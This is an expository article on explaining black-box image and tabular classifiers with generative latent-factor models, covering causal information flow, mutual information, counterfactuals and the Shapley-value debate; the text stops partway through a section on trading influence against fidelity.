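# Explaining Black-Box Classifiers with Generative Latent-Factor Models

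## What a latent-factor explanation is

A latent-factor explanation describes which properties of the data a trained classifier depends on. To produce one, a researcher trains a second model to generate inputs from a short list of numbers, called latent factors. The researcher then changes one factor at a time and records how the classifier's output changes. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) gave the approach a causal formulation for classifiers that assign a probability to each class.

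A handwritten 8 closes the two loops that a 3 leaves open, but handwriting also varies in stroke thickness and slant, and all three properties affect the same pixels. A saliency map, a common kind of explanation for image classifiers, colours each pixel by its relevance to the output. If the map for a classifier that separates 3s from 8s highlights the left edge of a 3, where the strokes would have to meet to make an 8, the classifier may be responding to the gap, the thickness of the ink around it, or a slant that moved the stroke. The map looks the same in each case. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues ran four methods of this kind on the task and found that none could separate the loops from thickness or rotation. In their own method, a single latent factor turned 3s into 8s without changing the writing style.

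Photographs raise the same difficulty. Heat maps highlight a region but don't show whether its colour or its shape decided the outcome, Lang and Mosseri (2022) object in *Introducing StylEx*, a Google Research post about a method for explaining photograph classifiers. According to *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024), methods that score extracted patches of an image do no better, because they reveal only attributes that have a location. Slant has no location because it is a property of the whole digit.

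### Classifiers, aspects and factors

A black-box classifier is a trained model that a researcher can query for class probabilities and explain without using its inner workings. Some methods, including the one by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, also need the model's gradient, which measures how quickly each class probability changes when an input value changes slightly. Query access does not always include this. For example, a bank that lets outsiders submit applications and see the decisions does not necessarily give them its model's gradient.

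A post-hoc explanation comes from analysing a model after training. *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey by Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), contrasts this with restricting the model beforehand to a form simple enough to understand, which sacrifices some predictive performance.

A data aspect is a property along which inputs vary, such as stroke thickness or hair colour, whether or not it has a name. A latent factor is one coordinate of the short code from which a generator produces an input. It is called "latent" because nobody measured it. A dataset of digit images, for example, has no column for stroke thickness. The generator is the learned map from code to input, and an encoder is the learned map from input to code. With both, a researcher can encode a scanned 3 as eight numbers, change the fourth, and generate the digit again. A latent sweep repeats this over a range of values.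 Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, moved one coordinate from −3 to 3, kept the others at their encoded values and generated an image at each step. That range covers about 99.7 per cent of the values of a coordinate that follows a standard normal distribution.

The classifier's answer may flip from 3 to 8 at some point in a sweep. The image generated at that point is a counterfactual, a changed version of an input that receives a different output. Kaddour and colleagues define the usual counterfactual explanation as the nearest such input under a chosen distance measure, with optional constraints to keep it plausible. For example, a rejected loan applicant might be told that they would have been approved if their income were ten thousand dollars higher. A sweep searches less widely because it varies only one factor, but it also identifies which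 aspect of the input changed the answer.

A global explanation describes what the classifier depends on across a data distribution, while a local explanation describes what determined its output for one input. The same factors can be used for both. Sweeping a factor over many digits shows whether it matters in general, and the encoded values of one digit show where that digit lies along each sweep. Both kinds of explanation are about the model. Lang and Mosseri write that their method "explains a classifier, not reality", so an attribute that shifts the output of a perceived-age classifier need not differ between younger and older people.

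### How a generator turns a code into an input

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder, which treats every input as the result of two random steps: draw a code z from a fixed distribution, the prior, then draw an input x from a distribution that depends on z. A neural network, the decoder, computes that second distribution and serves as the generator. The encoder is another network, which outputs a mean and a spread for every coordinate of the code, so that each digit corresponds to a small cloud of codes. Training adjusts the two networks together to maximise

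E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where q(z | x) is the encoder's cloud for x and p(z) is the prior. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. If the model assumes Gaussian noise on the output, this amounts to reducing the squared error between the picture and its reconstruction, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) sets out. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it penalises clouds that stray from the prior. Without it the encoder could shrink every cloud to a point and scatter the points anywhere, and a code drawn from the gaps between them might decode to nothing recognisable. With it, the clouds fill the region that the prior covers, and a freshly drawn code usually decodes to a plausible digit.

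The usual prior is an isotropic Gaussian, in which each coordinate follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The coordinates are independent, so knowing one gives no information about another, and the density is a product of one-dimensional densities, p(z) = p(z₁) · p(z₂) · …. Because the penalty pulls the codes toward this distribution, it discourages dependence between coordinates. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) describes a decomposition of the penalty in which the term that discourages this dependence is the total correlation, KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(z_j)). It measures the divergence between the joint distribution of the codes across the dataset and the distribution they would have if their coordinates were independent.

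Independence does not guarantee disentanglement, the property that each factor controls one aspect. Rotating an isotropic Gaussian leaves it unchanged, so a model could rotate thickness and slant by 45 degrees into two new factors that are just as independent but each change both aspects. In *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, Allen (2024) shows that a restriction researchers commonly impose for computational convenience helps resolve this ambiguity by letting the encoder's clouds stretch along the coordinate axes but not diagonally. With a linear decoder, this restriction determines the factors up to their order and sign. For neural decoders, Allen derives a tendency toward disentanglement but not a guarantee.

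A generative adversarial network also starts from a random code, but it has no picture to reconstruct. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two networks against each other. The generator turns codes into images. The discriminator receives a real or generated image and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's accuracy and changing the generator to lower that accuracy. In theory, if the networks have unlimited capacity, training ends when the generated images follow the data distribution and the discriminator outputs one half for every image.

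The original GAN design has no encoder, so explaining a classifier's output for a given photograph first requires searching for the photograph's code by optimisation. Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021), in *Diffusion Autoencoders*, report that this search, known as GAN inversion, has difficulty reproducing the photograph faithfully. The generator can also collapse, producing the same image from many codes, in which case some of the variation in the data never appears in any sweep.

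Preechakul and colleagues built their own alternative on diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. Each step uses a network trained to predict the noise that has been added to an image. The starting noise can serve as a code, but it has as many numbers as the image, and blending two such codes does not produce a sensible blend of the two images. Preechakul and colleagues therefore added an encoder that compresses the image to 512 numbers, and supplied these to the denoising network at every step. As *DiffSDA* (2025) restates the mechanism, a linear function of this code rescales the network's internal features.

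Preechakul and colleagues run the steps backwards to recover a noise map, which holds whatever the 512 numbers leave out. Together, the map and the numbers reproduce the original almost exactly. Redrawing the noise while keeping the 512 numbers changed only minor details of hair, skin, eyes or mouth, whereas changing the numbers produced a different person. The researchers imposed no prior on the numbers, to keep them expressive. This is a drawback for anyone who wants separate factors, because the model lacks the pressure toward independence that a variational autoencoder gets from its prior.

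### Entropy and mutual information

A sweep displays an effect, but comparing factors takes a number, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues take theirs from information theory. The entropy of an uncertain outcome Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

the average uncertainty about Y before anyone observes it. For a fair coin this comes to log 2, or 0.693 nats (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms; 0.693 nats equal one bit). A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.325 nats, and a two-headed coin has none.

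Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands tails 90 per cent of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the entropy of the toss is 0.693 nats, but knowing which coin was drawn reduces it to 0.325 nats. The difference, 0.368 nats, is the mutual information between the coin and the toss. It would be zero if both coins were fair, and 0.693 nats if one had two heads and the other two tails, because the choice of coin would then determine the result.

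In an explanation, the value of a latent factor α takes the place of the coin and the classifier's output Y that of the toss:

I(α; Y) = H(Y) − E[H(Y | α)].

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that detects the colour of objects that vary in colour and shape. Sorting the objects by colour leaves little uncertainty about the output within each group, so the colour factor scores high, while sorting them by shape leaves the uncertainty roughly unchanged. With two classes, no factor can score above 0.693 nats. As they acknowledge, mutual information alone measures association. Interpreting it as causal influence requires further assumptions about how the factors, the input and the output relate.

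### Keeping the edits within the data

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues imagine a loan applicant who learns that the bank would have approved his loan if he had made a negative number of late payments. This could well be true of the classifier, since its formula can take any number as input, but it would not help him. They conclude that an explanation is meaningful only if it describes combinations of aspects that occur in the data. This requirement is different from feasibility. A younger applicant with the same income is a plausible data point, but, as Kaddour and colleagues note, a person cannot act on advice to reduce their age.

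Methods that delete pixels have the image version of this problem. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes one of them, Meaningful Perturbation, as a search for a compact mask whose removal from the image changes the prediction. A handwritten digit with a grey patch over its middle looks unlike any other digit in the dataset, so the class probability may fall because of the missing stroke or because of the patch. Masking also removes everything in the region at once, including loop, thickness and slant. With a generator, a researcher can instead resample one factor from the prior and get a complete digit that differs, for example, only in its slant.

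How well this works depends on how well the generator has learned the data. Independent factors can also cause problems when two attributes are correlated in reality, because they allow combinations that never occur. For example, a face generator with separate factors for age and beard can draw a bearded toddler. Kaddour and colleagues cite Cohen's finding that disentangled representations typically allow such impossible combinations. Each generator therefore has to be checked for whether its outputs stay within the data distribution, and a smooth-looking sweep of a factor is not enough to show that they do.

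### Aspects without labels

Other methods also explain a classifier in terms of aspects, but people supply the aspects. In TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a user provides examples of a concept, such as stripes, and the method measures how sensitive the output is to movement in the corresponding direction among the network's hidden activations. TCAV therefore needs labelled examples and access to the hidden activations, which a black-box classifier does not provide. Using a generator does not by itself remove the need for labels. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues point to earlier work by Goyal and others that used a generator to estimate the causal effect of concepts but still required labelled examples of each one.

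Labels give the result a name but limit what it can be about, since a set of striped images tests only for stripes. A latent-factor method learns its aspects from unlabelled inputs, so it can find one that nobody suspected. The drawback is that the factor has only a number, such as coordinate four of eight, and a person has to look at the sweep and decide what it shows. Lang and Mosseri leave this step to the user, who might look at a series of altered cat and dog pictures and conclude that slit-like pupils count toward "cat". Two users may interpret the same series differently. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues aim to separate the aspects that the classifier uses from those it ignores, and they do not require their factors to match nameable features.

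### The steps in order

Someone who sets out to explain a classifier in this way has five things to do:

1. Decide what it means for the output to depend on an aspect, and choose a measure of that dependence.
2. Choose a dataset, and train a generator on it or take one that already exists. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues note that the data need not be the classifier's own training set, but the explanation then concerns the aspects of whichever dataset the researcher chose.
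3. Check whether each factor controls one aspect, and whether the edited inputs still look like data.
4. Sweep the factors, record the class probabilities, and read off the global explanation and the local ones.
5. Test the result against the classifier, for example by randomising one factor across many inputs and measuring how far the classifier's accuracy falls.

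## Deciding what it means for the output to depend on an aspect

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues define dependence causally. A classifier's output depends on an aspect of the data if changing that aspect, while the others stay fixed, changes the output. Correlation is not enough, because an aspect can correlate with one the classifier uses without affecting the output. To quantify this dependence, they need a causal model of the factors, the input and the output, and a measure of influence within that model.

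### The causal graph

The model is a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. It contains the causal factors α, which should influence the output, the noncausal factors β, which only help to represent the data, the input X and the output Y:

α → X ← β, X → Y.

Each arrow into a node represents a mechanism. The generator produces X from α and β. The classifier assigns class probabilities to X, and Y is a class drawn with those probabilities. Since α and β are independent, the joint distribution is p(α) p(β) p(x | α, β) p(y | x).

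O'Shaughnessy and colleagues chose this graph using three principles. Its arrows must describe how the data are generated, not just which quantities correlate. Y must be the classifier's output, not the true label, so that the explanation covers the classifier's mistakes, such as reading every sloppy 3 as an 8. A causal path must also run from X to Y, because the classifier computes Y from X.

In the graph, α and β both have an arrow into X, so both could affect Y. They differ in the functions that the arrows represent. If the classifier ignores everything that β controls, changing β changes the image but not the output. The graph does not guarantee this, so training has to produce it.

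### Setting a value and observing it

An intervention, written do(·), sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of what normally determines it. Kaddour and colleagues explain it with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which the season t affects both how long a lawn sprinkler runs (d) and how much rain falls (r), and together these determine how slippery the pavement is (s). p(s | d) describes how slippery the pavement is on days when the sprinkler happened to run for, say, ten minutes. If those days fall mostly in the dry season, p(s | d) mixes the effect of the sprinkler with the effect of scarce rain. p(s | do(d)) describes how slippery the pavement would be if someone ran the sprinkler for ten minutes whatever the season.

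The joint distribution in this example is p(t) p(d | t) p(r | t) p(s | d, r). The intervention removes the factor p(d | t), because the season no longer affects how long the sprinkler runs, and leaves the other factors unchanged. This rule, called truncated factorisation, works for any such graph.

### Information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, a preprint that became a journal article in 2008, used interventions to measure the strength of a causal effect. They compare the idea to tracking water in a river by adding a dye that does not occur there naturally. Any dye found downstream must have come from the place where someone poured it in. In a causal network, the dye is a value chosen at random and set by intervention. For discrete variables, the information flow from U to V is

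I(U → V) = Σ_u p(u) Σ_v p(v | do(u)) log [ p(v | do(u)) / Σ_u′ p(u′) p(v | do(u′)) ].

The fraction compares the distribution of V after setting U to u with the average of that distribution over all settings. If every setting gives the same distribution, the fraction is always 1 and the flow is zero. Replacing each do(u) with an ordinary observation of u turns the formula into mutual information.

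One of Ay and Polani's examples shows that mutual information can suggest a causal effect where there is none and miss one that exists. Two variables, X and Y, both copy a fair coin W. (X and Y here are not the input and output of a classifier.) Seeing X reveals Y, so they share one bit of mutual information. But setting X to a different value doesn't change Y, so the information flow from X to Y is zero. A third variable, Z, is 1 if X and Y differ and 0 if they agree. Since X and Y always agree, Z is always 0 and has no mutual information with W. But if Y is held fixed, W determines Z through X, and the information flow from W to Z is one bit.

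### Why mutual information is enough in this graph

Interventional probabilities are usually hard to obtain from observations. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues avoid the difficulty by proving that in their graph the information flow from α to Y equals the mutual information I(α; Y). The reason becomes visible when one writes out the output distribution after setting α and after merely observing it:

p(y | do(α)) = ∫∫ p(y | x) p(x | α, β) p(β) dx dβ

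p(y | α) = ∫∫ p(y | x) p(x | α, β) p(β | α) dx dβ

The expressions differ only in the last factor. α and β are independent, so p(β | α) = p(β) and the distributions are equal. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues obtain the same equality from the do-calculus, Pearl's rules for replacing interventions with observations. The relevant rule permits the replacement if removing the arrows that leave α leaves no connection between α and Y. This condition holds here because the only other way to reach Y is through β, and nothing connects α to β.

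The rest is substitution. In the formula for information flow, p(y | α) replaces p(y | do(α)), and the average in the denominator becomes ∫ p(α′) p(y | α′) dα′ = p(y). This leaves

I(α → Y) = E[ log ( p(y | α) / p(y) ) ] = I(α; Y).

If the factors are not independent, the equality can fail. Suppose α and β always have the same value, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier's output depends only on β. Observing α then reveals the class, so the mutual information is 0.693 nats, but setting α has no effect, so the information flow is zero. Drawing the factors separately from the prior avoids this problem. It can arise when a researcher computes mutual information from the codes that an encoder assigns to real images, because those codes may be correlated.

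### Comparison with the average causal effect

A more familiar measure is the average causal effect, the difference in the mean output between two settings of a factor:

E[Y | do(α = a)] − E[Y | do(α = b)].

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues reject it because it captures only changes in the mean. They also reject analysis of variance, which captures only second-order statistics. They want a measure that detects any functional dependence.

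Consider a classifier that flags handwriting with a strong slant in either direction. Let the slant α follow a standard normal distribution, and let Y = 1 exactly when |α| exceeds 0.674. Half of a standard normal distribution lies within 0.674 of zero, so the classifier flags half of all samples and H(Y) = log 2. Knowing α removes all uncertainty about Y, so I(α; Y) = log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. Yet moving α from −1 to +1 does not change the mean output, because the classifier flags both values.

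Moving α from 0 to 1 instead gives an average causal effect of 1, so the failure comes from the choice of the two settings. A plot of the mean output over the whole range of α would show it dropping to 0 at −0.674 and returning to 1 at 0.674. For a two-class output, the mean is the probability of class 1, so this curve fully describes the effect of α alone. Mutual information summarises the curve in one number without a choice of settings, but it discards the direction of the effect, which the researcher has to find by varying α over its range.

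Mutual information also weights each value of α by how often it occurs. If the classifier flagged only samples with |α| above 3, its output would still depend entirely on slant, but it would flag about 0.27 per cent of samples. H(Y) and I(α; Y) would both fall to about 0.019 nats. A factor that decides the output in rare cases can therefore have a low score, whereas comparing α = 0 with α = 4 would give the largest possible average causal effect.

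### Estimating the measure by sampling

The integrals have no closed form when the generator and the classifier are neural networks. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues estimate I(α; Y) by drawing samples:

1. Draw a value of α from the prior.
2. Keep it fixed, draw many values of β, generate an input from each pair, and query the classifier for its class probabilities.
3. Average these probabilities. The result estimates p(y | α).
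4. Repeat for many values of α, and average the results to estimate p(y).
5. Compute the entropy of p(y), and subtract the average entropy of the p(y | α).

In the slant example, four draws of α might be −1.2, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.9, with corresponding flag probabilities of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Each distribution has zero entropy. Their average has a flag probability of one half and an entropy of 0.693 nats, so the estimate is 0.693 nats.

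For the classifier of 3s and 8s, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues drew 100 values of α and 25 values of β for each α, so each estimate took 2,500 generated images. They recomputed the estimate at each of 8,000 training steps, for a total of 20 million classifier queries. That many queries are easy to run on a small network on the researcher's own machine, but expensive if the classifier is behind a paid interface.

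Small samples also push the estimate upward. With 25 draws of β, the averages in step 3 differ by chance from one α to the next, even if α has no effect. If a two-class classifier is always certain and assigns half the inputs to each class, this chance variation alone produces a score of about 0.02 nats. The score falls to about 0.001 nats with 500 draws, the number O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used to analyse simple linear generators. A small positive score for a noncausal factor is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses it.

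### Conditioning on the other factors

I(α; Y) averages over β, which can hide an interaction between α and β. Suppose Y = 1 when α and β have the same sign. For any fixed α, half of the values of β have the same sign as α, so the probability of class 1 is always one half and I(α; Y) = 0. But with β fixed, the output flips whenever α changes sign. The conditional version, I(α; Y | β), measures the information α gives about Y when β is known, and here it equals 0.693 nats. It corresponds to Ay and Polani's information flow with β held at a set value.

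O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that the two versions are related by

I(α; Y | β) = I(α; Y) + I(α; β | Y).

The last term measures a dependence between the factors that appears only once the output is known. The paper illustrates this with paintings at an auction that sell for their beauty or their historical value, two properties it assumes are independent. Someone who learns that a painting sold despite having no historical value can infer that it is probably beautiful. Statisticians call this explaining away.

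Training on the conditional version rewards a generator for creating interactions between α and β. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use the unconditional version because their learned factors need not correspond to nameable properties, and so need not show this pattern. The conditional version is safer for auditing a generator that is already trained, because it cannot miss such an interaction.

The same problem arises among several causal factors. If the output depends on whether α₁ and α₂ have the same sign, each scores zero alone, but together they score 0.693 nats. Ranking factors by their individual scores would place both at the bottom. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues therefore compute the score for all causal factors jointly during training.

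### Whether the causal language adds anything

The NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues doubted that it needed causality. One pointed out that α and β are root nodes (no arrows lead into them), which makes interventions trivial. Another wrote that in such a simple chain the causal arguments reduce immediately to information arguments, and considered the equality closer to an observation than a result. A reviewer who preferred the word "informative" feared that readers would expect the method to uncover causal connections between features. Two of the four reviewers raised their scores after the authors replied and promised to revise the storyline.

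O'Shaughnessy and colleagues base the causal interpretation on their own modelling decisions. The reviewers were right that the proof is short and that the measure would be the same without the causal vocabulary. But one reviewer's claim that no measure of statistical association can ever measure causality is too strong. A drug trial can estimate a causal effect from the association between treatment and recovery because the drug is assigned at random. Sampling α from the prior serves the same purpose as random assignment.

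The experiment establishes that the latent factor, acting through the generator, affects the classifier's output. If the factor changes both slant and thickness, the score measures the effect of changing them together. Calling the factor "slant" would then be a mistake, and using a causal graph would not prevent it.

### When the aspects are correlated

Concepts that people have labelled come with the correlations they have in the world. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, allow for this in their graph. Concepts such as "car" and "bicycle" produce an image, the image produces the output, and hidden common causes may link the concepts. Their measure is the average causal effect of the presence of a concept C:

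CaCE(C, f) = E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)],

where f(X) is the classifier's output for the image X. If cars and bicycles often appear together, a classifier's bicycle score will correlate with cars even when editing the cars out would leave the score almost unchanged. The causal concept effect of cars is then close to zero.

Goyal and colleagues tested this on images of a single bar, either horizontal or vertical and either red or green. The network had to classify the orientation. In a skewed dataset, 90 per cent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network still learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar did not change its prediction, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero. TCAV, the concept-vector method, gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0. Mutual information computed on this dataset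 would also be misleading. If the orientations are equally common and the classifier is perfect, the mutual information between colour and output is 0.368 nats, although the information flow between them is zero.

Recolouring a bar is easy, but removing a car from a street scene requires a generator. Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder whose decoder receives the concept label along with the latent code, then generated pairs of images with the same code and opposite labels. But the decoder learns from the same photographs, in which cars and bicycles are correlated, so it may draw a car whenever the label specifies a bicycle. The measured effect of bicycles would then include the effect of cars. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this and expect their method to reduce confounding but not eliminate it. Their definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others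 stay fixed, which is impossible for mutually exclusive concepts.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues object that the causal concept effect has the same limits as the average causal effect. The objection is valid for graded aspects such as slant. But a concept that is either present or absent has only two settings to compare, and for a two-class classifier its causal concept effect is zero exactly when its information flow is zero.

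Independent latent factors remove the confounding from the graph, but colour and orientation are still correlated in the data. A generator trained on the skewed bars might learn one factor that changes both, so the factors need checking.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers who score input features, such as age or income, have argued for years over a closely related problem. Many of them use Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. The method starts with no features known, reveals them one at a time, and records how the expected output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change when it is revealed, taken over all possible orders. Researchers disagree about how to fill in the features not yet revealed. The observational version uses values that typically accompany the known ones, while the interventional version draws values from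 the data without regard to the known ones.

Suppose a model outputs x₁, and x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁. Both features have mean 0, and both equal 1 for the input being explained. The interventional version gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because the model does not use x₂. The observational version gives each 0.5, because learning either one reveals the output.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on health data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index. Interventional values gave the index no credit, but observational values did, because it correlates with features that the model uses. An engineer who wants to know what the model computes would call this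 credit an error, while a regulator who suspects that a model has reconstructed an excluded attribute from the others might want to see it.

The best case for being true to the model comes from rejected loan applicants who want to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set them to their averages one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. However, the test favours that ranking by design. In a linear model, a feature's interventional Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, which is how much the prediction changes when the test sets that feature to its average. The test still matches the applicant's situation, since an applicant gains nothing by changing a feature that the model ignores.

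Being true to the data suits a scientist who cares more about nature than about one particular model. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Observational Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they spread credit across each group. Interventional values achieved similar results with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients across correlated genes. This approach took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours.

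In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make a more general case against the interventional version. The data manifold is the region of input space that real data occupy. Combining some pixels of one digit with the remaining pixels of another produces an image outside this region, where the model wasn't trained and its output may be arbitrary. To demonstrate the problem, they generated data with 20 features that normally agree, along with outliers in which the first five disagree with the rest. A detector identified the outliers with perfect accuracy. They counted an explanation as correct if those five features received the five highest scores. When the explanations were computed with off-manifold inputs, a quarter were wrong with minimal noise in the data and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. The error rate was far lower when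 the inputs stayed on the manifold. The off-manifold explanations failed because combining inputs broke the correlations between features and so created new outliers.

Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, then fine-tuned a copy to suppress its dependence on sex. The two networks made the same predictions for 98.5 per cent of the data. The off-manifold score for sex nevertheless fell to zero in the copy, while on-manifold scores remained similar for both. An off-manifold score of zero therefore does not rule out discrimination. However, the on-manifold score cannot distinguish a model that uses sex directly from one that uses features correlated with it.

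The disagreement has continued. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended the interventional version for almost all uses, arguing that the observational one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the observational version in risk management because the interventional one can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features. The 2026 taxonomy treats the versions as answers to different questions and notes that they give the same values only when the features are mutually independent. It also describes a compromise that computes interventional values but restricts them to combinations on the manifold.

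Chen and colleagues had already suggested another solution, re-expressing the model in terms of independent underlying factors, and a latent-factor explanation does this. If the factors are independent, setting one gives the same answer as observing it, for the same reason that information flow equals mutual information. If the generator is good, every edited input also stays on the manifold. However, the explanation covers only inputs that the generator can produce, so two classifiers that agree on all of those receive the same explanation, however differently they behave elsewhere. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) points out that users and regulators may want to know how a deployed model handles hypothetical cases off the manifold, and for that they need a method that deliberately leaves it.

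## Training the factors against the classifier

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues include the information flow from the factors to the classifier's output in the training objective, so what each factor controls depends partly on the classifier. A researcher could instead train the generator on the data alone, measure each factor's information flow afterward, and keep the factors with high scores. But a single factor might then change several aspects of the data at once, only some of which affect the classifier's output.

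### The objective

The latent code consists of K causal factors α and L noncausal factors β. Training searches for the generator g that maximises

I(α; Y) + λ · D(p(g(α, β)), p(X)).

The first term is the causal influence of α, which equals the mutual information because the factors are independent. The second term, data fidelity, is high when the distribution of generated inputs, p(g(α, β)), resembles the data distribution, p(X). The weight λ balances the two. With λ = 0, the generator could produce meaningless patterns, as long as the classifier confidently assigned them to different classes.

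The objective contains no penalty for influence that comes from β. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues concluded that, in general, nothing guarantees that β has no effect on the output. This is correct, but a high score for α leaves little room for β. The factors are independent, so their information about Y cannot overlap:

I(α; Y) + I(β; Y) ≤ H(Y).

For two equally common classes, H(Y) is 0.693 nats. If α accounts for 0.65 nats, the noncausal factors β together can account for at most 0.043. The same limit applies to the conditional mutual information, I(β; Y | α), so β cannot have a large effect through interactions with α either.

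### One training step

For images, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, and its usual training objective (the reconstruction term minus the divergence from the prior) serves as the fidelity term. In their experiment on handwritten 3s and 8s, each training step works as follows:

1. Encode a batch of 64 real digits, decode them again, and compute the fidelity term.
2. Draw codes from the prior, decode them, and query the classifier on the 2,500 resulting images.
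3. Estimate I(α; Y) from the class probabilities.
4. Add λ times the fidelity term, and adjust the encoder and the decoder to increase the sum. The classifier itself stays fixed.

Step 2 takes its codes from the prior, so the influence term acts directly only on the decoder. The encoder adapts through step 1, where it has to produce codes that the decoder can turn back into the original digit.

Step 4 requires the classifier's gradient. To improve the decoder, the training algorithm calculates how a small change in each decoder weight would affect the influence. The weights affect the pixels of the generated digits, which in turn affect the class probabilities, and the classifier's gradient describes this second effect. A researcher who could only query the classifier might estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time, but with 784 pixels this would take 785 queries per image and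 about two million per training step. For a decision tree, the exact gradient would be useless because the output is constant within each region of the input space, making the gradient zero almost everywhere. After training, sweeping the factors requires only ordinary queries.

### A linear classifier

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analyse the objective first in a case simple enough to solve. The data follow an isotropic Gaussian, the generator is linear, and the classifier is

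p(Y = 1 | x) = Φ(aᵀx),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The vector a points in the direction in which the probability of class 1 rises fastest, and its length determines how sharply the classifier switches between classes.

Take two-dimensional data, a vector a of length 5, one causal factor and one noncausal factor. The generator produces x = w_α α + w_β β without added noise, where w_α and w_β are perpendicular directions of length 1. If w_α lies at an angle θ to a, then

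aᵀx = 5 cos θ · α + 5 sin θ · β,

up to the sign of the second term, which doesn't matter because β is symmetric around zero. Now set α to a value t. The random variation of β makes aᵀx a normal variable with mean 5t cos θ and variance 25 sin² θ. The average of Φ over a normal variable with mean μ and variance s² is Φ(μ / √(1 + s²)), so

p(Y = 1 | α = t) = Φ( 5t cos θ / √(1 + 25 sin² θ) ).

Turning w_α away from a reduces this formula's numerator, because α then moves the input less far toward the decision boundary. It also increases the denominator, because β then also moves the input across the boundary and obscures the effect of α. The influence is H(Y) minus the entropy of these probabilities, averaged over all values of α.

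| Angle between w_α and a | p(Y = 1 \| α = 1) | I(α; Y) in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 45° | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0 |

At 45 degrees, α has a third of its maximum influence. Even at 0 degrees, the influence is below 0.693 nats because the classifier is uncertain about inputs near its boundary.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove the result for any number of dimensions, N, with one causal factor and N − 1 noncausal ones. By symmetry, half the generated inputs fall on each side of the boundary, so H(Y) is log 2 for every choice of directions. Only the average of H(Y | α) can vary, and it is smallest when w_α is parallel to a and every noncausal direction is perpendicular to a. The fidelity term reaches its maximum for any set of perpendicular directions of the right length, so any positive λ leads to the same solution.

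When the data alone do not determine the rotation of the factors, the classifier contributes to training through the influence term, which selects the rotation in which a single factor accounts for the entire effect on the output.

When features are correlated, a causal factor can also change features that the classifier ignores. Suppose that two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, have a correlation of 0.9 and that the classifier uses only the first. A generator that reproduces the data exactly gives α the greatest influence by making it equal to the first feature. Because of the correlation, raising α by 1 then also raises the second feature by 0.9, so the sweep of α doesn't show that the classifier ignores the second feature. The sweep of β does show this, because only the second feature changes and the output stays the same. A researcher therefore has to look at the noncausal sweeps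 before interpreting a causal factor.

### How λ trades influence against fidelity

In the linear case both terms favour the same directions. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues contrast it with an "and" classifier, which assigns a high probability to class 1 only when two conditions hold:

p(Y = 1 | x) = σ(a₁ᵀx) · σ(a₂ᵀx).

Here σ is another S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular. There are two causal factors and no noncausal ones.

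The conflict is easy to calculate in a simplified case where the classifier is perfectly sharp (Y = 1 exactly when both features are positive) and the generator adds no noise. The factors then determine the input, which determines the output, so I(α; Y) equals H(Y). The influence therefore depends only on how evenly the generated inputs divide between the two classes.

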